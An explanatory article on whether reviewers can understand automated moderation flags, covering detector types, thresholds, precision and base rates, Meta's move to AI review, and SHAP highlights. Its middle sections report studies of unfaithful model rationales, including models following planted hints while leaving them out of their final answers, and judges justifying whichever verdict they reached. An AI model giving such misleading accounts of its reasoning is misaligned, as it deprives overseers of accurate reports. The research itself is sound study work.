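# Can human reviewers explain automated content moderation flags?

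## How automated flags are made and how they reach a reviewer

Content moderation means checking what people post, send or upload against a platform's written rules, known as its policy. On large platforms and AI services, software does most of the checking. When the software detects an item that may break a rule, it raises a flag, which either triggers an immediate action, such as removal, or sends the item to a human reviewer, who confirms or rejects the flag. Reviewers have job titles such as moderator, rater or analyst, and many companies use outside contractors for this work.

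In an invented example, a man uploads a photograph of a box of tablets to a social network that forbids private sales of medicine. His caption reads "Moving abroad on Friday, 20 left, message me". Software scans the photograph and caption, and one detector gives the post a score of 0.83 for drug sales. The network automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or higher and ignores those below 0.60, so it queues this one for review. Some hours later, the post reaches a reviewer who reads the man's language and handles drug cases. Her screen shows the post, the label "restricted goods" and perhaps the score. She reads the caption as an offer to sell and confirms the flag. The network removes the post, and the man may appeal.

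The reviewer can tell a colleague that the post came down because the policy forbids private sales of medicine and the caption offers tablets to strangers. The rule and the facts that show the breach are the ground of the flag. The cause of the flag is whatever led the software to score the post at 0.83. It may have been the caption, a likeness between the photograph and pictures in old drug adverts, or a number next to the words "message me". The reviewer cannot tell from her screen what the cause was, and how much of it she could ever learn depends on the kind of detector.

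### Four kinds of detector

The simplest automated method is a keyword rule, which flags any text containing a word or pattern on a list that someone has written. A rule for drug sales might look for the name of a medicine close to "message me". The flag can include the name of the rule and the exact words that matched, so a reviewer can see what triggered it. But keyword rules do badly at identifying actual violations, because a nurse who warns against a drug uses the same words as a dealer, and dealers change their spelling. Reviewers may also see marked words that have nothing to do with the flag. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives its reviewers a tool that marks slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, with pop-up notes on what certain words mean. A marked slur helps a reviewer understand the post, but something else in it may have triggered the flag.

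Hash matching compares a file's hash, a short digital fingerprint computed by software, with a list of hashes from files that people have already judged. A cryptographic hash matches only identical copies, since changing one pixel gives a completely different fingerprint. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image, so the software counts any two fingerprints within a set distance of each other as a match. Platforms rely on such lists to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The reviewer can receive the matched file, or its entry on the list and the label it carries. This makes the cause of the flag clear, but the reason for it is somebody's earlier judgment of another copy. If that judgment was wrong, or if a perceptual hash matched two different pictures, the software repeats the mistake for every copy it finds. A list of known files also cannot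 catch an image that nobody has judged yet.

To flag new material, a platform needs a classifier, a trained model that scores each item for one kind of violation. Engineers train it on thousands or millions of examples that people have labelled. Willner (2026) points out in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that a classifier trained on hate speech learns what hate speech looks like in those examples, not what a given policy says about it. (Willner co-founded Zentropi, which develops a competing kind of tool, but his description is the standard one on this point.) When the policy changes, people have to relabel the examples and engineers have to retrain the model, which Willner says has taken weeks or months. Until they finish, reviewers have to apply the new policy to items the classifier flagged under the old one.

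A classifier can pass on only a category and a numerical score. The score is easy to misread. A score of 0.83 does not mean that 83 out of 100 such posts break the rule, unless engineers have checked the scores against outcomes on similar posts and adjusted them. The score is the result of a long calculation over learned weights and does not contain a reason that someone could simply print out.

The newest detectors are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model receives the policy along with the post and returns a verdict, so a platform can change what the detector flags by editing the policy. Willner says he took about an hour to build a detector for requests to undress real people in pictures, using a written description and examples from the platform X. He had not tried it on a second set of examples, where he expected it to do somewhat worse. He also says his company's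 model, CoPE, returns a label in under a fifth of a second on a single consumer graphics card.

A language model can also write a rationale, a reason in ordinary sentences. For the tablets, it might write, "The caption states a quantity and invites private contact, which meets the definition of a sale." This gives the full ground for the flag, and the reviewer can check each part of it against the post. But the rationale may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report the true cause of the flag. Willner writes that even the most capable general models tend to classify in line with their own safety training, and his company had to train CoPE specifically to follow the policy text. A general model could therefore flag the tablets because of its safety training and then cite the policy it was given.

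In practice, platforms combine the four kinds. A platform may feed a hash match and a user's complaint into a classifier as extra signals, then have a language model check whatever the classifier flags. The flag on a queued post can therefore have several causes, and the label the reviewer sees may not show any of them.

### Thresholds and queues

Someone has to decide what happens to a post at each level of the score. Usually there are two cut-off points, as in the invented example. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the upper one. The system may remove a post if it is nearly certain that the post breaks the rules, and if it is less certain, it ranks the post for people to review. At the lower end, Meta was using language models by May 2025 to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that nothing was wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First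 Quarter 2025* (2025).

Reviewers are left with the posts that automated systems cannot classify confidently. Meta describes these as posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or images that depend on context. An explanation would help reviewers most with these posts, but a mid-range score alone explains very little.

Software first routes each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). It then ranks the posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Meta also has a separate channel, HIPO, for catching possible enforcement mistakes. A document in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, says HIPO ranks posts by the sensitivity of the topic, the probability of a false alarm, the number of views the post is likely to get, and who posted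 it. Reviewers look at HIPO posts only where capacity allows, so some may never get a second review.

Raising a threshold reduces mistaken removals but can let more violations through. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It then switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025. Most kinds of violation became no more common on the platform, but bullying and graphic violence rose slightly on Facebook, and Meta attributed part of the rise in graphic violence to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

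### Precision, recall and rare violations

Precision and recall measure how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all violations that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision, while one that flags only a few blatant cases may have the reverse.

Suppose that people upload 10 million images, of which 1,000 break a rule. The detector has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of those 1,000. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake, is 0.1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless images. Reviewers therefore receive 10,899 flags, of which only 900 are correct, a precision of about 8%.

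Nothing is the matter with the detector. Precision depends on how rare the violation is (the base rate) as well as on the detector. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the violation becomes more common and the detector stays exactly the same, the result changes completely:

| Violating images in 10 million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
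|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

A higher threshold makes flags more precise, but the detector misses more violating images. If the threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01% and the recall to 70%, then with 1,000 violating images the reviewers get 700 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, a precision of 41%. The detector misses 300 violating images instead of 100. A platform may accept those extra misses for mild insults. For CSAM it may prefer the lower threshold, even though that means a longer queue and reviewers who spend most of their time on innocent pictures. At a precision of 8%, a reviewer who rejected every flag without looking would be right eleven times in twelve, but would let through every violating image the detector had caught.

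Meta's published precision figures are far higher than 8%, but they measure accuracy at the end of the process, after thresholds and reviewers have filtered the flags. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the figure as the share of content the company acted on that really did break a rule. A system can therefore have 91% precision even if most of its detector's flags are wrong, provided that reviewers reject the wrong ones. Even a low error rate can mean many mistakes at this scale. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

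These measurements also depend on human reviewers, who label a sample of the content Meta acted on so that it can estimate precision. Meta may assign two reviewers to the same item, with a third to break a tie. Better reviewer training can change the measurements by itself, and Meta attributed most of an apparent increase in nudity and graphic violence in late 2025 to such training.

The "prevalence" figures that Meta publishes, such as the 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, are based on views rather than posts, so they are the wrong base rate for the formula. Meta explains in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. The share of posts that break the rule may be quite different.

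### Who still reviews in late 2026

Until recently, people reviewed the uncertain cases in the middle of the queue, but at Meta much of that work now goes to language models. Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Accenture is one of the companies that have supplied its reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The work that Meta considers better suited to machines includes repetitive review of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their methods. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), AI comes first only once it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of the company's tests.

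The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays the report and dates the first half of the shift to 2025; heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same proportions without that date. The reported half is a share of review requests, not of reviewers.

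Meta defends the change on quality, telling the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). The Financial Times report had included both figures five months earlier. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that there is no independent check of Meta's tests and no account of the method, what counted as a mistake or which languages were covered. In March, Meta had announced a narrower result for adult sexual solicitation, where its systems caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

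Even at face value, the 13% is a modest gain. If reviewers get 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models get 87 wrong. The 13% is also an average, so the models could still do worse than people in a particular language or on a particular subject.

Several Meta employees told the Guardian, anonymously, that Meta's automated moderation systems misread context, above all in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They said that some teams had shrunk by half and that users now found it much harder to reach a person who could reverse a decision. They also argued that each fault affects more users because the software works much faster than people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) offers some support for this last point, disclosing that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief period in late 2025. Insiders had earlier complained to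 the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies.

The employees and Meta may both be right, since the employees see the cases that go wrong and Meta sees average performance. Outsiders cannot tell without the test results. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for those results within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues want Meta to show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

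People are still part of the process. The models were trained on reviewers' past decisions, and Meta compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers before using it. Meta also says that people will keep making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and will play "a key role" in reports to law enforcement. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, the US channel for such reports. It is unclear whether "a key role" means that a person looks at every one of these reports or only a few.

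## What it means to explain a flag

The reviewer could explain why she confirmed the flag on the tablets in three ways. She could give the cause, which is what set off the software, if she knows it. She could give the ground, which is the rule and the words that broke it. Or she could give her own reason, which is what persuaded her to agree. Ideally her reason is the ground. But she may have confirmed the flag because the last nine flags in the queue were right, or because the account looked like one she had dealt with on Monday, and only then picked a rule from the menu.

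A complete ground includes more than the name of a rule. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well models reason about moderation policies, splits a policy into rules about content (what anyone can observe in the text and image), rules about context, and rules about justification (purposes that change how another rule applies). Some rules apply only if an item meets another rule, and many have exceptions. A reviewer who writes "restricted goods" has named only a category, so to give the ground she also has to show that the caption is an offer and that no exception covers it, such as one for pharmacies or news reports.

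### Where cause and ground come apart

A hash match shows the reviewer exactly what caused a flag. Suppose a human-rights group posts a clip from an armed group's propaganda film to document a killing, and the software matches the clip to a file on its list. The reviewer can look up the listed file and see how close the two fingerprints are. But if the policy forbids praise of the armed group and allows documentation, whether the post breaks the policy depends on the caption and on who posted the clip, and the software compared neither. The reviewer therefore knows the flag's full cause but does not yet have a ground for it.

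The tablets may be the opposite case. Suppose the detector reacted to a number followed by "message me", a pattern common in old drug adverts. The reviewer is right to confirm the flag, because the post does break the rule. But the same detector would also flag a photograph of someone's paperbacks with the same caption.

When a victim quotes the abuse she received, the flag has a cause but no ground. The abusive words in her post set off the detector, but she is mentioning them, not using them against anyone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites an earlier study of toxic-comment classifiers that listed this as a class of false alarm, with the example of someone reporting that they had deleted an insulting comment.

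The two kinds of post can be very alike. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,000 posts containing veiled slights against Black people with 1,264 in which Black users recalled such slights. Both sets dealt with themes such as appearance, criminality and ability, and both used first-person pronouns. A classifier trained to separate them was right 95.4% of the time, so the text does contain signs of which kind a post is. Most commercial toxicity tools do not make this distinction and return a toxicity score, which may be high for both.

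### Does naming the rule show understanding?

It is tempting to say that a reviewer who can name the broken rule understands the flag. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A flag is a claim that an item breaks a rule.
2. A person understands a claim if she knows what makes it true.
3. What makes this claim true is the rule, together with the facts in the item that breach it.
4. The reviewer can state both.
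5. So she understands the flag.

The problem is the first premise. A flag is both a claim about the post and something a particular system did. The reviewer understands the claim, but to understand what the system did, she would need some idea of how it would have treated a slightly different post. In the tablets case, she can state the rule and the facts perfectly and still have no idea that the system will flag the paperbacks next.

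The reviewer might work out what triggers the detector from its mistakes. After rejecting twenty flags on books and garden furniture, she will probably suspect the words "message me". But she can't learn this way from the violations the detector misses, because a dealer who writes "ask for prices" may never enter her queue. And every flag she confirms looks to her like a sign that the system is working properly.

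This is why some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a system will do after a change to its input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing the arithmetic, reduced this to 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had caused the error. Someone who blamed poor arithmetic would have been right that the original answer was wrong, but would have wrongly expected the error to persist after the renaming.

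Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied a similar test to models that name the rule behind a verdict. They gave seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download, the facts of a legal case and told them to name the authority they relied on. They then kept the facts and swapped the authority for an unrelated one, such as the ban on torture instead of the right to private life. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but when the authority changed, the verdict changed in only 30.0% to 76.7% of the cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, depending on the model and the pair of authorities.

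Some of that is legitimate, since a state may have violated neither article. Twelve cases about confidentiality agreements give a clearer measure, because the two clauses called for opposite answers. A model that applied the clauses correctly would have changed its verdict every time, but six models did so in only 50.0% to 66.7% of cases. Most comparisons had about thirty cases per model, so the differences between models mean little, and results from legal cases may not carry over to moderation flags. Still, a correct citation was clearly weak evidence that the verdict depended on the rule.

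A model's verdict can also change when a rule is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model judging an AI agent that had republished copyrighted health information. The model called the agent's conduct safe all three times. When the researchers replaced some words in the policy with synonyms, the model called the conduct unsafe and wrote that the agent had not checked whether it was authorised to use the material. Under another rewording, it still called the conduct safe and described the task as harmless and educational. Either rationale would look reasonable to a reviewer. This is one example, but it shows that a model can give a reason for whichever verdict it has reached.

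### Is the ground enough?

One could reply that none of this matters to the people affected, because users and courts are owed the ground for a removal. The man with the tablets wants to know which rule he broke and where, and a court hearing his complaint will ask whether he broke it. If he did offer medicine for sale, the removal was right, and it makes no difference to him that the software responded to the wrong words.

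A mathematical result in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) seems to support this. The paper treats an explanation as information whose value lies in improving decisions. It proves that an ideal decision-maker who already has the item and the system's verdict gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things.

The reply is right about a single verdict on a post that the reviewer can see in full, but the conditions of the proof limit how far it applies. The proof assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how items, verdicts and the truth are related, including the detector's tendencies. A reviewer does not know those tendencies. She may also lack some of what the detector had, such as the account's history or a user's complaint, in which case an explanation can give her new information.

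The cause of a flag also matters when the reviewer is unsure about a post. She will probably treat the flag itself as evidence, and how much it should count depends on what triggered it. If the detector reacted to something she had overlooked, she has a reason to look again, but if it reacted to "message me", the flag adds nothing to her own reading.

Even a user who wants to know only the grounds for a flag needs to know all of them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines requests that fail for several independent reasons, each enough for a refusal. An explanation that cites only one of them is accurate but useless as advice, because the request would still be refused after the user fixed that fault. The man could delete "20 left" from his caption, post again, and have the second post removed too.

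### What a reviewer may see on the screen

A platform can show a reviewer several kinds of explanation, but it can't honestly claim the same things for each. A raw score shows only that the detector ranked the flagged item above others.

Generic policy text is the easiest to produce. The software displays the policy paragraph that matches the flag's label, so every item with that label gets the same text. The reviewer learns which rule to consider but nothing about the post. Users often get little information too. Gunturi and colleagues note that people whose posts are removed may receive a vague notice about the terms of service, or no explanation.

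To find similar past cases, software turns each item into a list of numbers and finds the earlier items whose numbers are closest. It can show the nearest one with the same verdict, the nearest with the opposite verdict, or both. The platform can then say that these items resemble the new one by the software's measure and how reviewers judged them, but not that the resemblance caused the flag. The exception is a hash match, where the likeness to an old file is the cause. Guo and colleagues compared such examples with highlights on chest X-rays. Taken alone, the examples carried more information about the right decision than the highlights did, but both carried far less than the patient data.

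A structured explanation marks parts of the item and labels each with the element of the policy it meets. In the tablets example, "20 left" would be labelled "quantity" and "message me" would be labelled "private contact". The reviewer can check every label against the post, so this form is best for showing a ground. Whether it also reports the cause depends on how the system works. If separate detectors look for each element and a fixed rule combines their results, the labels are part of the cause, although what set off each detector may remain unknown. If a model adds the labels after reaching its verdict, they only justify that verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used the second arrangement for its written explanations. It asked the models for a decision first, then in a further turn for two or three sentences of explanation and exact quotations from the policy.

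### How software computes a highlight

A highlight marks the words or image regions that most affected the score. Most methods find them by perturbation, or altering the item and seeing how the score changes. The best-known is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

Take the comment "He called me an idiot" and an invented detector that scores it at 0.81 for abuse. Hiding and showing the five words in every combination gives 32 versions. Suppose that "He", "me" and "an" never affect the score, so that only four results matter:

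| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| neither "called" nor "idiot" | 0.05 |
| "called" | 0.09 |
| "idiot" | 0.65 |
| "called" and "idiot" | 0.81 |

Hiding one word at a time counts the joint effect of "idiot" and "called" twice. The score drops by 0.72 without "idiot" and by 0.16 without "called", for a total of 0.88, which is more than the comment's full score of 0.81. SHAP instead reveals the words one by one in each of the 120 possible orders and averages what each word adds. In half of the orders "idiot" comes before "called" and adds 0.60, and in the other half it comes later and adds 0.72, so its share is 0.66. "Called" adds either 0.04 or 0.16, so its share is 0.10. The two shares add up to 0.76, the difference between the full score and the score of 0.05 for a blank comment.

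A comment of thirty words has over a billion combinations, so the software tries a sample of them and estimates the shares. LIME, a related method, fits a simple weighted sum to the scores of the altered versions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that both methods produce a simple model meant to predict the complicated model's output on inputs close to a single item.

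For this comment, a platform could truthfully tell the reviewer that "idiot" raised the score more than any other word. But the writer is reporting an insult, and the highlight would look much the same if she had written "You are a complete idiot". A highlight also doesn't show why the detector gives a word so much weight.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked at highlights on wrong flags. They trained RoBERTa, a standard text model, on 20,000 reader comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 more. It classified about 94% correctly, but only 316 were toxic, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 92%. RoBERTa flagged 314 comments, 118 of them wrongly. On the wrong flags they examined, SHAP tended to put the weight on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term, that was not abusive in context. One of the wrongly flagged comments was a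 sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses".

Dhara and Sheth also tried Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the score is to each word along the way. It spread the weight over more of the comment, which made the result harder to read. A reviewer could therefore get two different accounts of the same flag from the same detector. They chose examples where the model was confident and interpreted them by eye, without measuring whether either kind of highlight was faithful. Their study suggests what highlights on false alarms can look like, but it doesn't show how often they reveal the cause.

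A different approach builds the highlight into the detector. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) trained one network to select words from a comment and another to classify the comment from those words alone. They worried that a short highlight would imply that the rest of the comment was harmless, so they added a third network to detect personal attacks in the remaining words and trained the first to leave none there. Here the highlighted words do determine the classification, but they don't explain why the first network selected them.

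### Reasons written by a model

A language model writes a rationale the way it writes anything else, by producing likely words given the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that the rationale describes what led to the verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations from those that merely convince people. A fluent rationale that cites the right rule is convincing even if it isn't faithful.

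*SMARTER* (2025) includes a rationale in which a Llama model finds that a post demeans gay people and meets the definition of hate speech, but then concludes that the post is "Normal". A reviewer would easily catch this contradiction. The problem is harder to notice in a case from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), where a model indicated that its reasons for calling a post toxic were sufficient. When the researchers asked what outside information it needed, it gave further reasons, which may have played no part in its original justification.

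Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Young then repeated the questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as classified by a judging model, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the hinted answer before.

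Those figures depend on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young thinks his more explicit hints may partly explain the difference. The earlier test also found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

The most important result for a reviewer is that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains of thought and 0.0% of its final answers. Young sees this as suppression, though short answers also leave out a lot for lack of space. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final rationale could miss information that appears in the chain of thought. In moderation, the number of complaints about a post could work much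 like one of these hints.

Mayne and colleagues make the case for the other side. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short profiles to judge, for instance whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then had to predict the verdict on a slightly different profile, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

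gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is a third, because the explanation removes a third of their errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained some information about how they decide. But in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into another group of pedestrians, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The average gain was lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. Moderation may be closer to the dilemmas, but the study did not test it.

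Findings differ on whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations beat those written by other models by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effect of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. They also gave a strong model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions.

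Training may help. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model to disclose that it was deferring to the user's opinion, which its explanations had previously left out. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the method's gain of 35 percentage points on planted hints shrank to 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Progress is also hard to measure, because a model can give different verdicts and explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

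A platform can edit the post and run the detector again, which is more direct than asking the model. If the score for the tablets post drops sharply without "message me" but holds without the photograph, the reviewer has learned something about the cause of the flag. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 edits, at one or two dollars with an expensive model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. A platform could afford this for a sample of flags or a disputed case, but hardly for every item in a queue of millions.

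## What reviewers know about the systems that flag content

A reviewer who understands the detector behind the tablets flag can predict what else it will flag and say which edit would lower a score. She notices when a flag is right only by luck. She can also say which posts the detector handles badly, such as sarcasm or posts in a language with few training examples.

A reviewer may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a reviewer who has rejected hundreds of flags on Urdu posts knows not to trust the detector in Urdu, but she may have no idea what makes it flag a post.

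### How to test it

The simplest test is to show a reviewer posts that the detector has already scored, hide the scores and ask her to predict which posts it flagged. But she can do well by knowing only the policy. The toxicity model that Dhara and Sheth trained classified about 94% of comments correctly, so anyone who could always recognise a toxic comment would have predicted about 94% of its classifications without knowing anything about the model.

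The test therefore needs plenty of posts the detector gets wrong, both harmless posts it flags and violations it misses. Suppose the detector is wrong on 20 of 40 test posts. A reviewer who relies only on perfect knowledge of the policy will predict 20 verdicts correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin. If she gets 32 right, she knows something about the detector.

The platform can test the other abilities too. It can ask the reviewer for the smallest edit that would remove a flag, make the edit and run the detector again. It can ask her to rank languages or subjects by how often the detector fails, then compare her ranking with the results of an audit. Testing whether she recognises a flag raised for the wrong reason is hardest, because somebody has to know the real reason first. The reason is easy to find with a keyword rule, but with a classifier, researchers might have to train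 one with a deliberate flaw and see whether reviewers find it.

Guo and colleagues are wary of judging explanations by whether people can predict a model's output or by how well people say they understand it. They consider both proxies only weakly tied to what explanations are for. A reviewer could predict every flag and still make poor decisions about the posts, so prediction is not a reliable measure of good decisions. But it measures what she knows about the detector fairly directly, and certainly better than asking her whether she understands it.

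### Why feeling sure is weak evidence

People readily give causes they have not observed, even for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers asked whether it could have played a part.

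Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they often name a cause that seems sensible, and they are right only when it happens to be the real one. A reviewer has even less access to a detector than to her own mind, so she will probably do the same when she explains a flag. She may usually be right about a crude detector of swear words. In the tablets example, though, she might name the photograph because it looks most like a drug advert to her, even if something else triggered the flag.

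Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied a related error, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. The drop was much smaller for knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and of procedures, such as how to cook a dish.

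A reviewer may judge fairly well how much she knows about the policy, because that knowledge is mostly of facts and procedures. Knowing what triggers the detector requires understanding a mechanism, and Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms most. People were also more overconfident about devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. Highlighted words might have a similar effect, since they show a little of the detector's mechanism, but the study did not involve software.

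### Rules that moderators write themselves

Some reviewers on Reddit do know what causes a flag. Volunteers moderate its communities, known as subreddits, and many use AutoModerator, a program that applies keyword rules they write themselves. According to *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023), AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that Reddit's moderators removed.

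An AutoModerator rule consists of one or more checks and an action. A check might look for certain words in a post's title, or for an account less than a week old. If a post meets every check, the program carries out the action, such as removing the post or reporting it to the moderators. The rule contains no learned weights, and anyone who knows the notation can read it.

In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied how Reddit moderators use AutoModerator, working as moderators themselves for over a year and interviewing 16 others. Moderators told them that AutoModerator made the work more efficient, but the study also found that moderators needed better tools for checking how their rules performed. The researchers suggested that even a count of how often each rule fired might help moderators understand what it was doing.

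Song and colleagues then interviewed five moderators who had set up AutoModerator themselves. None could find out what a new rule would catch before it went live. Two used spare accounts to publish test posts and see whether the program reacted, but a few invented posts are a poor sample of what thousands of users will write.

Two of the five also found it hard to tell which part of a post had set off which rule. One of them, who rated himself an expert, said the program sometimes picked out comments in which he could not find the word responsible. These are self-reports as well, and there are only a few. But he described looking for the cause and failing to find it, which is better evidence than a general feeling of understanding.

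The moderators were also more likely to learn about posts AutoModerator missed than about posts it wrongly removed. When it missed a bad post, other users reported it to the moderators' queue. When it removed a harmless post, the moderators usually found out only if the author complained or if they searched the log, which one of them said he didn't do often. A reviewer at a large company has the reverse problem because she rarely sees the misses, so neither she nor the moderators see enough of their system's errors to form an accurate picture of it.

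Song and colleagues built a tool to fill this gap and tested it with 20 moderators. The moderators wrote AutoModerator rules for 595 real posts from a subreddit about computing careers. One task was to catch posts from people without a computing degree who asked about getting a computing job. All 20 first wrote their rules with ordinary search and sorting tools. Ten then revised their rules with the same tools. The other ten used the new tool, which immediately showed which posts a rule would catch and which words had matched.

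For the ten moderators who kept the ordinary tools, the first version of the rule for this task caught between 0 and 349 posts. One moderator tried to improve a rule that caught 36 posts and ended up with one that caught 467. Six of the ten didn't change their rules in either task, saying they were already satisfied with them.

Six moderators whose rules had caught more than 50 posts narrowed those rules when they used the new tool. The posts caught by the ten moderators' rules also matched more closely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.16 on the careers task and from 0.61 to 0.73 on an easier task about Covid-19. Song and colleagues warn that moderators can agree on the same mistake. The researchers could not score the rules for accuracy because the two people they had hired to decide which posts a rule should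 catch disagreed too often.

Even the person who writes a simple, readable rule may not know what it will do, because its effect depends on posts that nobody has written yet. A tool that showed moderators the effects of their rules helped them change those rules, but nobody tested whether they had become better at predicting the effects without it.

According to the newsletter of the design firm ZURB, Reddit plans to move rule enforcement to a system called Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post matches the intent of a rule. If that happens, a moderator who searches a removed comment for the word that triggered the removal may not find one, because there may be no such word.

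### Choosing when to trust a classifier

A classifier has no rule that moderators can read, so they have to learn from its behaviour. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested whether people could work out when to trust one. They had a practical reason to study this, because they had once run a version of their toxicity model on a subreddit and the moderators asked them to switch it off for raising too many false alarms.

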